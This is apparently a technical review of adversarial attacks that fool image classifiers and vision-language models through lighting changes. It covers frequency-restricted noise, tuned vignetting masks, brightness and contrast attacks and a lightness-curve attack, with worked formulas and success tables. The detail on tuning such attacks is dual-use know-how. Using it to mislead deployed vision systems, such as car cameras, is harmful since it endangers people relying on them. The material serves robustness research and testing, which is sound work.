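In these measurements, contrast changes and fog are low-frequency. Training with random noise raised accuracy under shot noise by 24 points but lowered it under contrast changes by 25. The evidence that training on attacked images hurts accuracy under low-frequency changes is weaker. The network trained that way was 9 points less accurate on unaltered images, which more than accounts for its lower scores under contrast and brightness changes. Only its drop under fog was clearly larger than 9 points.

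Frequency is only part of the explanation, however. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, and its accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. Two changes can share a spectrum and still look very different, so a network trained on smooth noise may gain no protection against changes in light.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) had earlier restricted the attacker to changes that vary slowly across the image. The perturbation could use only the lowest frequencies of the cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, in each colour channel. The paper tested this restriction on ResNet50 with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box method that searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The norms below are converted from the paper's average squared errors.

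| Adjustable numbers | Attack success rate | Typical L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 2.0 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

If ResNet50 were equally sensitive to every frequency, an attacker with one sixty-fourth of the waves would need noise about √64 = 8 times as large. The noise only had to be 1.6 times as large, so ResNet50 is more sensitive to the low frequencies, on average, than to the rest. This is consistent with the heat maps because the lowest 2,352 numbers include some that describe waves repeating many times across the image, while the safe region Yin and colleagues found covers only the waves that repeat the fewest times.

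Sharma and colleagues tested whether low-frequency attacks succeed because of the low frequencies or just because the search is smaller. They compared attacks restricted to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies on 1,000 ImageNet-type images. In one setting, each attack kept about 18% of the frequencies. Low frequencies always worked best, so a smaller search alone doesn't explain their success. Compared with unrestricted noise, low-frequency attacks were stronger only against defended models, and they were weaker against an undefended network.

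The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the attack's success rate against a defended network fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with only the lowest four in each direction. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small images, which have too few frequencies to separate clearly.

### Newer models

More recent work confirms that frequency matters, but results differ on which frequencies matter most. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. They attacked images, removed the high frequencies and then restored them step by step. The harmful part of the noise was in the middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks, and in the low and middle frequencies for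 transformers. That would make smooth changes a greater concern for transformers, but the study used the small images of CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a standard ImageNet vision transformer relies strongly on middle frequencies, and less on high ones than the corresponding CIFAR-10 model. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. The training method in *FastDINOv2* (2025) reduced errors in some frequency bands and increased them in others.

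*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs that classifies an image by matching it to written labels. A low-frequency attack needed a perturbation limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found a much smaller difference in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. At 8/255, low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79.0% of 400 samples and high-frequency attacks on 82.3%. Both findings could be true, because 8/255 may be a large enough limit for either kind of attack to succeed.

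In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) applied 78 variants of common changes to images shown to vision-language models. About 76% of the test cases were mainly low-frequency and 4% mainly high-frequency. The high-frequency changes disturbed the answers least in three of four experiments. The changes were not matched for size, so this result may only mean that common changes such as blur and dimming are larger, not that the models are less sensitive to fine noise.

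### Do smooth changes survive processing better?

Sun and colleagues argue that filters remove high-frequency noise, that rounding erases it, and that it is hard to reproduce with physical materials. They use all three points to motivate their attack, and the evidence for each is different.

Saving an image file rounds pixel values to whole numbers, which erases only very faint noise. A change smaller than half a step disappears, but a change of two full steps survives intact. The typical change in the unrestricted attack by Guo and colleagues was about 1.3 steps, so rounding would probably erase part of it. A brightness shift of 0.1 is 25.5 steps, and rounding alters it by at most 2%.

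JPEG compression distorts fine detail more than uniform brightness changes. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, splits each block into waves and rounds their strengths, usually more coarsely at high frequencies. In common JPEG software at quality 75, the rounding interval in the brightness channel is 8 for a block's average term and 50 for its finest wave. A brightness shift of 25.5 steps changes the average term by 204, so it survives almost unchanged. A checkerboard of plus and minus two steps has a total strength of 16 in the block, less than half the interval of 50. If the original block has little fine detail, rounding removes the finest wave.

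Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of processing with a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's labels. The ordinary version made no progress against JPEG at quality 75 or against rounding to 3 bits (eight levels per channel). The low-frequency version succeeded against both and reduced the average squared error to about 0.001, an L2 norm of 12.3, after 30,000 queries. The processing was in place during the search, so the attack could adapt to it. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can find smooth noise that still fools the classifier after compression, but not how often a finished image survives compression that the attacker did not expect.

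Denoising usually averages neighbouring pixels. Averaging over 3 by 3 pixels shrinks a checkerboard pattern to one ninth of its strength but leaves a uniform shift unchanged. In tests by Nie and colleagues, noise limited to 1/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to zero, and a low-pass filter brought it back to 30.5%, compared with 63.9% on clean images without the filter. Sharma and colleagues tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition, including a learned denoiser and a median filter. These added almost no protection against low-frequency noise, and the attack succeeded as often with the learned denoiser as without it.

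These attacks used low-frequency noise with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, not vignettes or tone curves. The closest evidence on lighting itself comes from Yin and colleagues, whose low-pass filter lowered accuracy under contrast changes from 82% to 69%. The contrast changes were standard corruptions, not attacks. Yin and colleagues also warn against treating a filter that removes high frequencies as a defence, because an attacker can search the remaining frequencies for errors.

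The claim that lighting changes survive re-photography better than high-frequency noise is mostly untested. Camera sensors lose fine detail, which should weaken the noise, but printed noise has still fooled classifiers, and automatic exposure can cancel a uniform change in brightness. None of these frequency studies ran a fair comparison, which would mean printing both kinds of altered image and photographing them under the same conditions.

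### Fewer numbers to adjust

These lighting changes have far fewer adjustable numbers than pixel noise, which has 150,528 for a 224 × 224 RGB image, one for each color channel of each pixel. A uniform brightness shift has one, the basic attack in *AVA* has four, and the lightness curve of Sun and colleagues has 64 when it consists of 64 segments.

In the earlier two-pixel example, a brightness change gained little because the gradients partly cancelled. The effect can be much stronger in a full image. If gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i and ε is a small limit on each value, the best noise and the best uniform shift raise the loss by about

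$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\,\Big|\sum_i g_i\Big|$$

If the signs of the gradients were random and independent, the second sum would typically be smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. Real gradients are not random, so the factor differs between images. In the table above, the drop to 56% success with 147 numbers shows the same limitation.

Having few parameters also makes thorough testing possible. In an 8-bit file, there are only 51 whole-number brightness shifts between −0.1 and +0.1, from −25 to +25 steps. A tester can try all 51 on a photograph and know for certain whether any changes the label. Four parameters with 20 settings each give 160,000 combinations, which take under three minutes to test at 1,000 images per second. For the 64-segment curve, even two settings per segment give 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take more than 500 million years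 to test at the same speed.

A grid of settings for a continuous parameter, such as focal length, can still miss a failure between two neighbouring points. The tester can rule this out only with a mathematical proof of robustness, which uses a limit on how fast the classifier's margin changes. The result also applies only to the photographs and type of change tested. The second version of the attack in *AVA*, whose mask varies from pixel to pixel, has far too many parameters to test on a grid.

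## How can vignetting be tuned to mislead a classifier?

*AVA* describes two versions of the vignetting attack. One simulates a lens and tunes the four numbers that describe it. The other starts with the same lens but gives each pixel its own brightness factor, so it is less clearly vignetting. On a standard set of 1,000 photographs, the four-number version misled the tested classifiers on 9 to 21% of images, and the per-pixel version misled them on 97 to 99%.

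### Tuning four numbers

The paper calls the four-number version "radial-isotropic", meaning that it treats all pixels at the same distance from the centre alike. (This is exact only without tilt.) The attack multiplies the image by the Kang-Weiss mask V = A · G · T. It adjusts the inverse focal length 1/f, the geometric coefficient α, the tilt angle τ and the direction χ of the tilt axis to maximise

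$$J(V) + \lambda_f f^2 - \lambda_\alpha \alpha^2$$

J(V) is the classifier's loss on the darkened image. The other two terms reward a long focal length and penalise a large α, and their weights λ were both 1 in the experiments.

Consider one pixel at distance R = 1 from the centre, with f = 2, α = 0.2 and no tilt:

$$A = \frac{1}{(1 + (1/2)^2)^2} = 0.64, \qquad G = 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8, \qquad T = 1$$

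The mask value is V = 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512, so a stored value of 0.60 becomes 0.307.

Whether the attack raises α depends on how the loss responds to it. The mask value at this pixel falls by 0.64 per unit of α. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the darkened pixel is −0.5, darkening the pixel raises the loss, and the pixel contributes (−0.5) × 0.60 × (−0.64) = +0.19 to the gradient for α. The attack adds up the contributions of all the pixels and uses only the sign of the total. If the total is positive, α rises by a fixed step of 0.0125, to 0.2125. The mask value then falls to 0.504 and the pixel to 0.302.

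The attack updates the other three numbers simultaneously in the same way. It repeats the procedure until the classifier gives a wrong label or 40 rounds have passed. The steps are 0.0125 for the focal-length parameter and 0.01 radians for the two angles. Forty steps of 0.0125 add up to 0.5, which is the bound on 1/f and on α. The angles have a bound of 30° but can move only 0.4 radians (23°) in 40 rounds, so the bound on tilt never takes effect. The direction χ does not change in the first round because the search starts without any tilt, and turning the axis of a zero tilt has no effect.

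### What the budget allows

The starting values make the budget harder to interpret. The search begins with 1/f = 1 and the other three numbers at zero, while the bound on 1/f is 0.5. If the bound limits 1/f itself, as the formula implies, the search starts outside the permitted range. If it limits the distance from the starting value, 1/f can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5.

The two readings allow very different vignettes. The paper gives no unit for R, but it cannot be pixels, because with a focal length of 1 a point ten pixels from the centre would keep only 0.01% of its value. If R is 1 at the corners of the image, a focal length of 2 leaves the corners with 64% of their stored value. This is the strongest vignette that the focal length alone can produce under the literal reading, which requires a focal length of at least 2. The other reading makes 2 the maximum, so 64% is the weakest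 vignette, and the search starts at a focal length of 1 with the corners at 25%, which darkens the photograph heavily before any tuning.

With a weight of 1, the reward for a long focal length rises from 1 to 4 when f goes from 1 to 2. To offset that gain, a stronger vignette would have to raise the loss by 3, which means dividing the probability of the true class by about 20. The penalty on α, in contrast, is never more than 0.5² = 0.25. If the researchers implemented the objective as printed, the focal-length reward would strongly favour weak vignettes and the penalty on α would hardly matter.

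The paper's tests are consistent with this. Raising the weight on the focal-length term lowered the success rate of the per-pixel version, while changing the weight on α had almost no effect. The success rate of the four-number version rose when the researchers loosened the bound on α but fell when they loosened the bound on the focal length. The drop is odd because a wider range still includes every earlier setting, so it cannot make the best available attack worse. But it can make the search perform worse if it lets the focal length grow and the vignette fade.

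### Freeing every pixel

According to *AVA*, the first version has too few adjustable numbers to succeed often or transfer well, and the second is meant to fix this. The second, "radial-anisotropic" version keeps A and T but replaces the formula G = 1 − αR with a separate value at every pixel. A 224 by 224 pixel image then has 50,176 values if the three colour channels share one factor at each pixel.

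To keep the picture natural, the attack is supposed to leave the centre alone. It draws a closed curve around the middle of the image and adds a penalty for changes inside it:

$$J(V) - \lambda_g \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{inside}} (G_i - G_{0,i})^2 + \lambda_f f^2 - \lambda_\alpha \alpha^2$$

G₀ is the value from the lens formula. Outside the curve, G can take whatever values raise the loss. The rationale is that viewers expect the edges of a vignetted photograph to be darker, so they are less likely to notice a manipulation there.

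The curve can move during the search. If it shrinks, more pixels become free and the attack becomes stronger. Moving a curve point by point is awkward when it has to split in two or merge with another, so the attack uses a level-set method. The idea resembles contour lines on a map. Treat G as the height of a landscape and choose a level z. The curve is the contour at height z, and the protected region is all the ground above it:

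$$\text{inside} = \{\, i : G_i > z \,\}$$

Changing the surface moves its contour automatically, and one peak can become two without special treatment. With α = 0.2, G₀ falls from 1 at the centre to 0.8 in the corners, and the contour at z = 0.9 is a circle of radius 0.5, which covers about 39% of a square image.

### A protected region that starts empty

The experiments used z = 1, a setting at which the method does not work as described. The search starts with α = 0, so G is 1 at every pixel. No pixel is above the level of 1, so the protected region is empty. A positive α does not help, because it lowers G₀ everywhere except at the exact centre, where G₀ stays at 1.

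Once the search begins, G can rise above 1 at some pixels because the printed constraints limit only the four lens numbers. Those pixels, which the attack has brightened relative to the lens formula, then enter the protected region. They can be anywhere in the image and need not form a patch in the middle.

However, the paper's final formula marks the protected region with the Heaviside function H, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and multiplies each change by H(G) without subtracting z. G starts at 1 and moves by at most 0.5 in 40 rounds, so H(G) is 1 everywhere and the penalty covers the whole image. The paper also calls the Heaviside function differentiable, which is true only of a smoothed version. A smoothed function of G − z would be one half at every pixel at the start, so the penalty would again be the same in the centre and at the edges.

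These readings produce very different attacks. If the penalty covers a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving every value of G by one step adds 50,176 × 0.0125² ≈ 7.8 to the penalty. To offset that through the loss, the attack would have to divide the probability of the true class by about 2,500. If the region is empty, the same move adds nothing. Raising the weight λ_g lowered the success rate in the experiments, so the penalty must have applied to some pixels at some point. The paper doesn't link to code that would show which ones.

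### Is the second version still vignetting?

The per-pixel version is close to a standard noise attack. Write x for the original pixel value and x′ for the altered one, so that x′ = x · A · G · T. The effect of one G value on the loss is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial G_i} = x_i A_i T_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x'_i}$$

The factor x · A · T is positive for any pixel that is not black, so both gradients have the same sign. Each round therefore follows the rule of the fast gradient sign method, except that each pixel's step is proportional to its brightness instead of constant. If the colour channels share one factor, the sign comes from a weighted sum over the three. For a central pixel with a stored value of 0.60, one step is 0.0075, or about two levels in an 8-bit file. Forty steps in the same direction would change the pixel by 0.30, many times what noise attacks usually allow. The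 attack stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, so most changes are probably much smaller.

The G values of two neighbouring pixels can also change in opposite directions, so they can differ by 0.025 after one round. Under the lens formula, neighbours in a 224 by 224 image can differ by only about 0.003, even at the largest α within the bound.

Models of real lenses need far fewer parameters. *VR-NeRF* (2023), a system that reconstructs walkable rooms from photographs, corrects its wide-angle cameras with the Kang-Weiss factor 1 − αr. It fits three parameters per camera: α and the two coordinates of the point from which it measures r. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator for robotics, uses only one. To find it, the paper averages 20 photographs of a pile of white paper, taken in a dark room with a 5 mm lens at f/1.6, and fits a straight line between the measured loss of light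 and the loss predicted by the cosine-fourth law. The measurements followed the line's trend but scattered noticeably around it, perhaps because of the shape of the aperture or the structure of the lens.

Both systems also fit one mask to a camera and use it for every picture. A lens at a given setting darkens every photograph in the same way, whereas *AVA* computes a new mask for each image. An investigator with several attacked photographs, supposedly from one camera, could look for differences in their vignetting.

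There are arguments for still calling this vignetting. The mask starts as a lens mask, and it multiplies the image, so black areas stay black, unlike with added noise. The paper also describes its examples as smooth and realistic, and points to visible noise in examples from rival attacks. However, it does not measure how smooth the masks are, and smoothness is what separates a vignette from noise.

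A simple test would be to average G over each ring around the centre and run the classifier on the result. If the label stays wrong, the darkening with distance is responsible. If the correct label returns, the attack depended on differences between pixels in the same ring, which no lens formula without tilt can produce. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to describe the per-pixel version as "brightness noise on top of a vignette".

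### Success rates

*AVA* tested both versions on four convolutional networks and three sets of images. For the DEV set, which contains 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, the researchers used pretrained networks. They trained the networks themselves for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny ImageNet, which has images of 64 by 64 pixels. They also ran five rival attacks, two of which are useful for comparison. One is a noise attack that repeats the fast gradient sign method and carries over some momentum from earlier steps. The other, cAdv, changes the colours of a photograph.

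The table gives white-box success rates in percent.

| Images | Attack | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DenseNet121 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEV | Four-number vignetting | 9.4 | 15.0 | 13.1 | 20.7 |
| DEV | Per-pixel vignetting | 96.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| DEV | cAdv | 81.6 | 88.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| DEV | Momentum noise | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Four-number vignetting | 6.2 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
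| CIFAR-10 | Per-pixel vignetting | 36.0 | 74.2 | 45.8 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | cAdv | 12.8 | 21.2 | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Momentum noise | 80.8 | 96.7 | 79.0 | 97.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Four-number vignetting | 21.6 | 25.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Per-pixel vignetting | 69.4 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 96.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | cAdv | 34.2 | 50.7 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Momentum noise | 91.2 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

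On DEV, the percentages for the two vignetting attacks match whole numbers of images out of 929, 903, 903 and 851, so they probably count only photographs that each network first labelled correctly. On that reading, ResNet50 made 87 errors out of 929 when the attack tuned four numbers and 899 when it tuned a free factor at every pixel.

The per-pixel version was weakest on CIFAR-10 and strongest on DEV. This order fits the number of adjustable values, since a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and a Tiny ImageNet image has 4,096. The four-number version, which has the same number of values at any image size, did best on Tiny ImageNet. The datasets also differ in their classes and in how the networks were trained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of values.

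The results for the four-number version are the most relevant to ordinary vignetting, and they are fairly reassuring. On DEV, 79 to 91% of the photographs kept their correct label. Those photographs may still be vulnerable, because 40 gradient steps from a single starting point can miss a harmful setting that a systematic grid would find.

It is also unclear how much the tuning contributed. The paper reports no success rate for a fixed or random vignette of similar strength. If the search does start with dark corners, some of the 87 errors on ResNet50 may be on photographs that any strong vignette would have caused it to misclassify. Running the classifier once on the search's starting images would have shown how many.

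### Transfer to other networks

For each dataset, the researchers also tested the images made against each network on the other three, which gives 12 pairings. The table shows the average success rate over the three target networks on DEV, in percent.

| Network used to make the images | Four-number vignetting | Per-pixel vignetting | cAdv | Momentum noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.8 | 21.9 | 31.7 | 14.2 |
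| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.1 | 22.5 | 38.1 | 20.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.7 | 21.8 | 24.3 | 10.8 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 6.5 | 19.0 | 28.6 | 13.1 |

*AVA* claims a much higher transfer rate than the other attacks "in most cases". On DEV, this is true of the noise attacks but not of cAdv, which transferred better than per-pixel vignetting in all 12 model pairings. On CIFAR-10, per-pixel vignetting was the best attack in every pairing, with rates between 15 and 30%. A survey of car cameras, *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), ranks per-pixel vignetting first or second throughout, including on Tiny ImageNet. This is slightly too generous, because momentum noise also did better than vignetting when DEV images were made with EfficientNet-B0 and tested on MobileNet-V2, at 31.3% against 28.9%.

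Vignetting transferred between networks better than noise did, but the attacks were allowed different amounts of change, and larger changes usually transfer better. The comparison therefore does not show that different networks share a weakness to vignetting. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes minimal changes, fooled its target on every DEV photograph but transferred at no more than 2%. Per-pixel vignetting darkens large parts of the image and adds fine variations, and either could explain its transfer. The four-number version, which only darkens, transferred at 3 to 7%. Without the rate for an untuned vignette, it is impossible to tell whether even this small effect comes from the tuning.

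### Ordinary vignetting and newer models

Untuned vignetting does not always hurt a vision system. The survey of car cameras describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers added vignetting to KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a moving car, and ran a car detector on them. Precision, the share of reported cars that were real, rose from 83.12% to 88.96%. The detector also found more cars near the edges, where the images were darkest. According to the survey, precision alone does not establish a benefit, since it does not count the cars that a detector misses.

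The survey contrasts this result with *AVA* and suggests that degrading images may help with simulated data but hurt with real data. That explanation is doubtful because KITTI consists of real photographs. A more obvious difference is that this experiment measured car detection under an ordinary vignette, while *AVA* measured classification under masks chosen to cause errors. The survey also calls for more experiments, which is more reasonable.

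No later attack appears to have tuned a vignette against a classifier, and nobody seems to have published a test of either version on a vision transformer or a CLIP model. The four networks in *AVA* date from 2016 to 2019. The closest newer attack, in *When Lighting Deceives* (2025), targets several versions of CLIP. It simulates a group of light sources and adjusts them to lower the probability of the correct label, with an extra term that stops the lights from collapsing into a single point. These lights can brighten any part of the scene, so the results don't show how CLIP would respond to darkening around a fixed centre.

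Most benchmarks leave out vignetting as well. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) tested 65 ImageNet networks on lens faults such as astigmatism and coma, which blur the image without darkening its corners. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on 49 kinds of image change, including brightness, contrast and gamma but not vignetting.

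*RoHOI* (Wen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is one benchmark that does include vignetting. It tests systems that detect interactions between people and objects, such as a person riding a bicycle, and applies an ordinary vignette at five levels of severity. A similar test for classifiers would be easy to build and would provide the missing baseline for *AVA*, especially if it included a grid search over the four lens numbers.

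## How far can global brightness and contrast changes mislead?

Vignetting treats pixels differently depending on where they are. A global change applies the same rule to every pixel, and brightness and contrast together need only two adjustable numbers:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(c\,(x-m)+m+b\big)$$

The contrast factor c stretches or squeezes the pixel values around a pivot m, usually the image's average or a mid-grey of 0.5. The brightness shift b then moves them all up or down. With m = 0.5, c = 1.3 and b = 0.1, a stored value of 0.2 becomes 0.21 and 0.8 becomes 0.99. A value of 0.9 would become 1.12, so it is clipped to 1.

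The meaning of "contrast" depends on the pivot. Multiplying every pixel by 1.3 is a contrast change with a pivot of zero, and it brightens the whole picture. It is equivalent to a contrast factor of 1.3 around mid-grey plus a brightness shift of 0.15.

### Finding the worst setting

Because brightness and contrast are only two parameters, a tester can try a grid of values. Brightness shifts from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01 and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.3 in steps of 0.02 give 41 × 31 = 1,271 versions of each photograph. At 1,000 images per second, testing them all takes about 1.3 seconds per photograph.

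A gradient search needs fewer versions. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered pixel value i, the gradients for the two parameters are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = \sum_i g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial c} = \sum_i g_i\,(x_i - m)$$

Both sums leave out clipped pixels, because a small change in b or c does not move them.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the values were 0.8 and 0.4 and the gradients were +1.0 and −1.5. With the pivot at the pixels' average of 0.6, the gradient is −0.5 for brightness and +0.5 for contrast, so the attacker darkens the image and raises its contrast. Setting b = −0.05 and c = 1.1 changes the pixels to 0.77 and 0.33 and raises the loss by about 0.075. Increasing the earlier example's single brightness factor by 12.5% raised the loss by only 0.025, because it increased both brightness and contrast, and only the contrast increase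 helped the attacker.

### Worst-case results for ordinary networks

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) built an attack that chains changes of hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast with pixel noise, mainly to train networks to resist such combinations. They also ran each change as a separate attack. The brightness attack adds a value between −0.2 and 0.2 to the pixels. The contrast attack multiplies the pixels by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, which also changes the overall brightness because it scales the values around zero.

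Each search starts at a random setting and takes up to ten steps of fixed size in whichever direction raises the loss. It stops as soon as the network gives a wrong label. The table shows the results, in percent, for networks with ordinary training. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The success rates count only images that the network originally labelled correctly.

| Images and network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, brightness attack | Accuracy, contrast attack | Success, brightness | Success, contrast |
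|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 95.2 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet34 | 94.0 | 89.1 | 91.3 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| SVHN, WideResNet34 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

These effects are small for such large changes. Pixel noise limited to 4/255 reduced the same ImageNet network's accuracy to zero, although the brightness attack could change each pixel almost 13 times as much. Changing hue alone was more effective than changing brightness alone, with a success rate of 34.3% on ImageNet, but the attack could shift hue all the way around the colour wheel.

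The true worst case is somewhat higher than the table shows. A range of ±0.2 contains 103 whole-number shifts in an 8-bit file, while one search tries about ten settings. Hsiung and colleagues also found that their attacks succeeded about 2 points less often if the search continued after its first success, so the search sometimes finds a harmful setting and then moves away from it.

They prefer the gradient search to a grid because it found more errors with much less computation when they combined five kinds of change. With 20 settings for each change, a grid has 3.2 million combinations, while five gradient searches of ten steps for each change take about 250 steps in total. This argument does not apply to brightness alone, where a grid of 103 settings takes little computation and misses no errors.

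The paper gives no result for attacks that combine only brightness and contrast. The closest evidence comes from attacks that also change hue, saturation and rotation. Those three changes alone reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy to 33.4%. Adding brightness lowered it to 25.8%, and then adding contrast lowered it to 21.1%. Together, brightness and contrast lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects on unaltered photographs.

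*CARBEN* (2022), a demo of these attacks, compares the brightness attack to adjusting a camera's aperture. The comparison is loose because adding 0.2 turns a black pixel dark grey, whereas a wider aperture leaves it black, so the shift looks more like haze.

Some noise attacks also use brightness changes. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack*, randomly dim the image while they search for pixel noise, so that the noise depends less on the network used to make it. For noise made on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, this raised the success rate from 48.1% to 71.4%. The noise still causes the errors, so we can't infer much from these rates about how well a network copes with changes in brightness.

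### Average results for newer models

Recent tests of brightness and contrast mostly measure average performance. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine common edits to photographs, over ranges meant to be realistic. They tested a large CLIP model and DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on unlabelled images, with a simple classifier on top. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Food101 is a set of food photographs.

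| Model and images | Unaltered | Brightness changes | Contrast changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 68.4 | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 86.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| CLIP, Food101 | 92.0 | 88.4 | 90.9 |
| DINOv2, Food101 | 94.1 | 90.8 | 91.8 |

*DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2 (2023), has the best ImageNet-C score among the models in its comparison, but that score combines every type of corruption, not just brightness and contrast. Models of the same kind can also differ in robustness. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), brightness and contrast changes barely affected CLIP (2021), but more than moderate changes clearly hurt ALIGN, which is also trained on image-text pairs.

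Saxena and colleagues tested vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. A strong reduction in brightness lowered the average score of nine models by only 1.6 points. Automatic contrast stretching did not lower it, and histogram equalisation, which spreads the pixel values evenly over the available range, lowered it by 3.5 points. All these changes keep lighter pixels lighter than darker ones.

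Changes that reverse this order lowered scores more. Inverting an image, as in a photographic negative, lowered the score by 10.1 points. Inversion is the two-parameter change with c = −1 and m = 0.5, far outside the range that Hsiung and colleagues allowed. Solarisation, which inverts only the pixels above a threshold, lowered the score by 5.6 points even at low severity. On a second benchmark, which relies less on the images, inversion lowered the score by only 1.4 points.

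Average accuracy can also hide new errors when corrections elsewhere offset them. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found that mild corruptions can raise a model's accuracy through unstable changes from wrong to right answers. Suppose dimming 1,000 photographs turns 40 right labels into wrong ones and corrects 30 others. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, even though the attack succeeded on 40 photographs.

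A tester who has saved the model's predicted label for every photograph at every setting can find the worst case over those settings without running the model again. The tester counts the photographs that the model misclassifies at one or more settings.

Liu and colleagues measure something closer to the worst case, using the model's internal representations. CLIP and DINOv2 represent each image as a point on a sphere of radius 1. For each photograph, the researchers find the smallest ball that encloses the points for all its edited versions. A single version that lands far from the others makes the ball larger. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the ball's radius grew, so a tester could use the radius to select photographs for a full search without their labels. The radius does not show whether the model mislabels any particular version.

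### The lightness attack

The attack by Sun and colleagues is also global, but it replaces the two parameters with a flexible curve. It converts the image from red, green and blue to LAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness, one for colour from green to red, and one for colour from blue to yellow. The attack changes only the lightness channel, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and then converts the image back.

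The curve divides the lightness scale into T equal pieces, each with its own slope θ. For a lightness x in piece t, the output is

$$F(x) = \frac{T}{\sum_i \theta_i}\left(\theta_t\Big(x-\frac{t-1}{T}\Big)+\sum_{i<t}\frac{\theta_i}{T}\right)$$

The second term in the large brackets is the curve's height at the start of piece t, and the first term is its rise within that piece. The factor in front divides by the average slope, so the curve always ends at 1.

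For example, a curve's four pieces could have slopes of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 1. A lightness of 0.3 lies in the second piece and becomes 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.55. A lightness of 0.7 lies in the third piece and becomes 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.85. This curve brightens the image, especially the darker tones, and keeps the order of light and dark.

The slopes 2, −1, 2 and 1 also average 1, but the second piece now runs downhill. The table compares the two curves.

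| Original lightness | Slopes 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Slopes 2, −1, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second curve makes a surface at 0.25 lighter than one at 0.50, although it was originally darker. Photo-editing tools usually prevent such reversals by requiring the curve to have a positive slope. Sun and colleagues dropped this requirement because it kept their success rate about 10 points below that of comparable attacks.

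They also start the search from random slopes between −0.2 and 0.8, not from the original image. If the draw is uniform, about 13 of the 64 slopes start out negative, and the random starting curve moves the middle tones by about 0.06, or 15 levels in an 8-bit image. The search then takes 100 gradient steps to lower the margin, until a wrong class leads by 0.2.

The resulting images looked unnatural, so Sun and colleagues added two constraints. One, the range constraint, keeps the new lightness values between the darkest and lightest values in the original photograph. This limits the attack much more on a misty photograph, which has a narrow range of lightness, than on one that already contains both black and white. The curve also fixes both ends of this range, so the attack cannot shift the lightness of the whole image up or down as a brightness change does.

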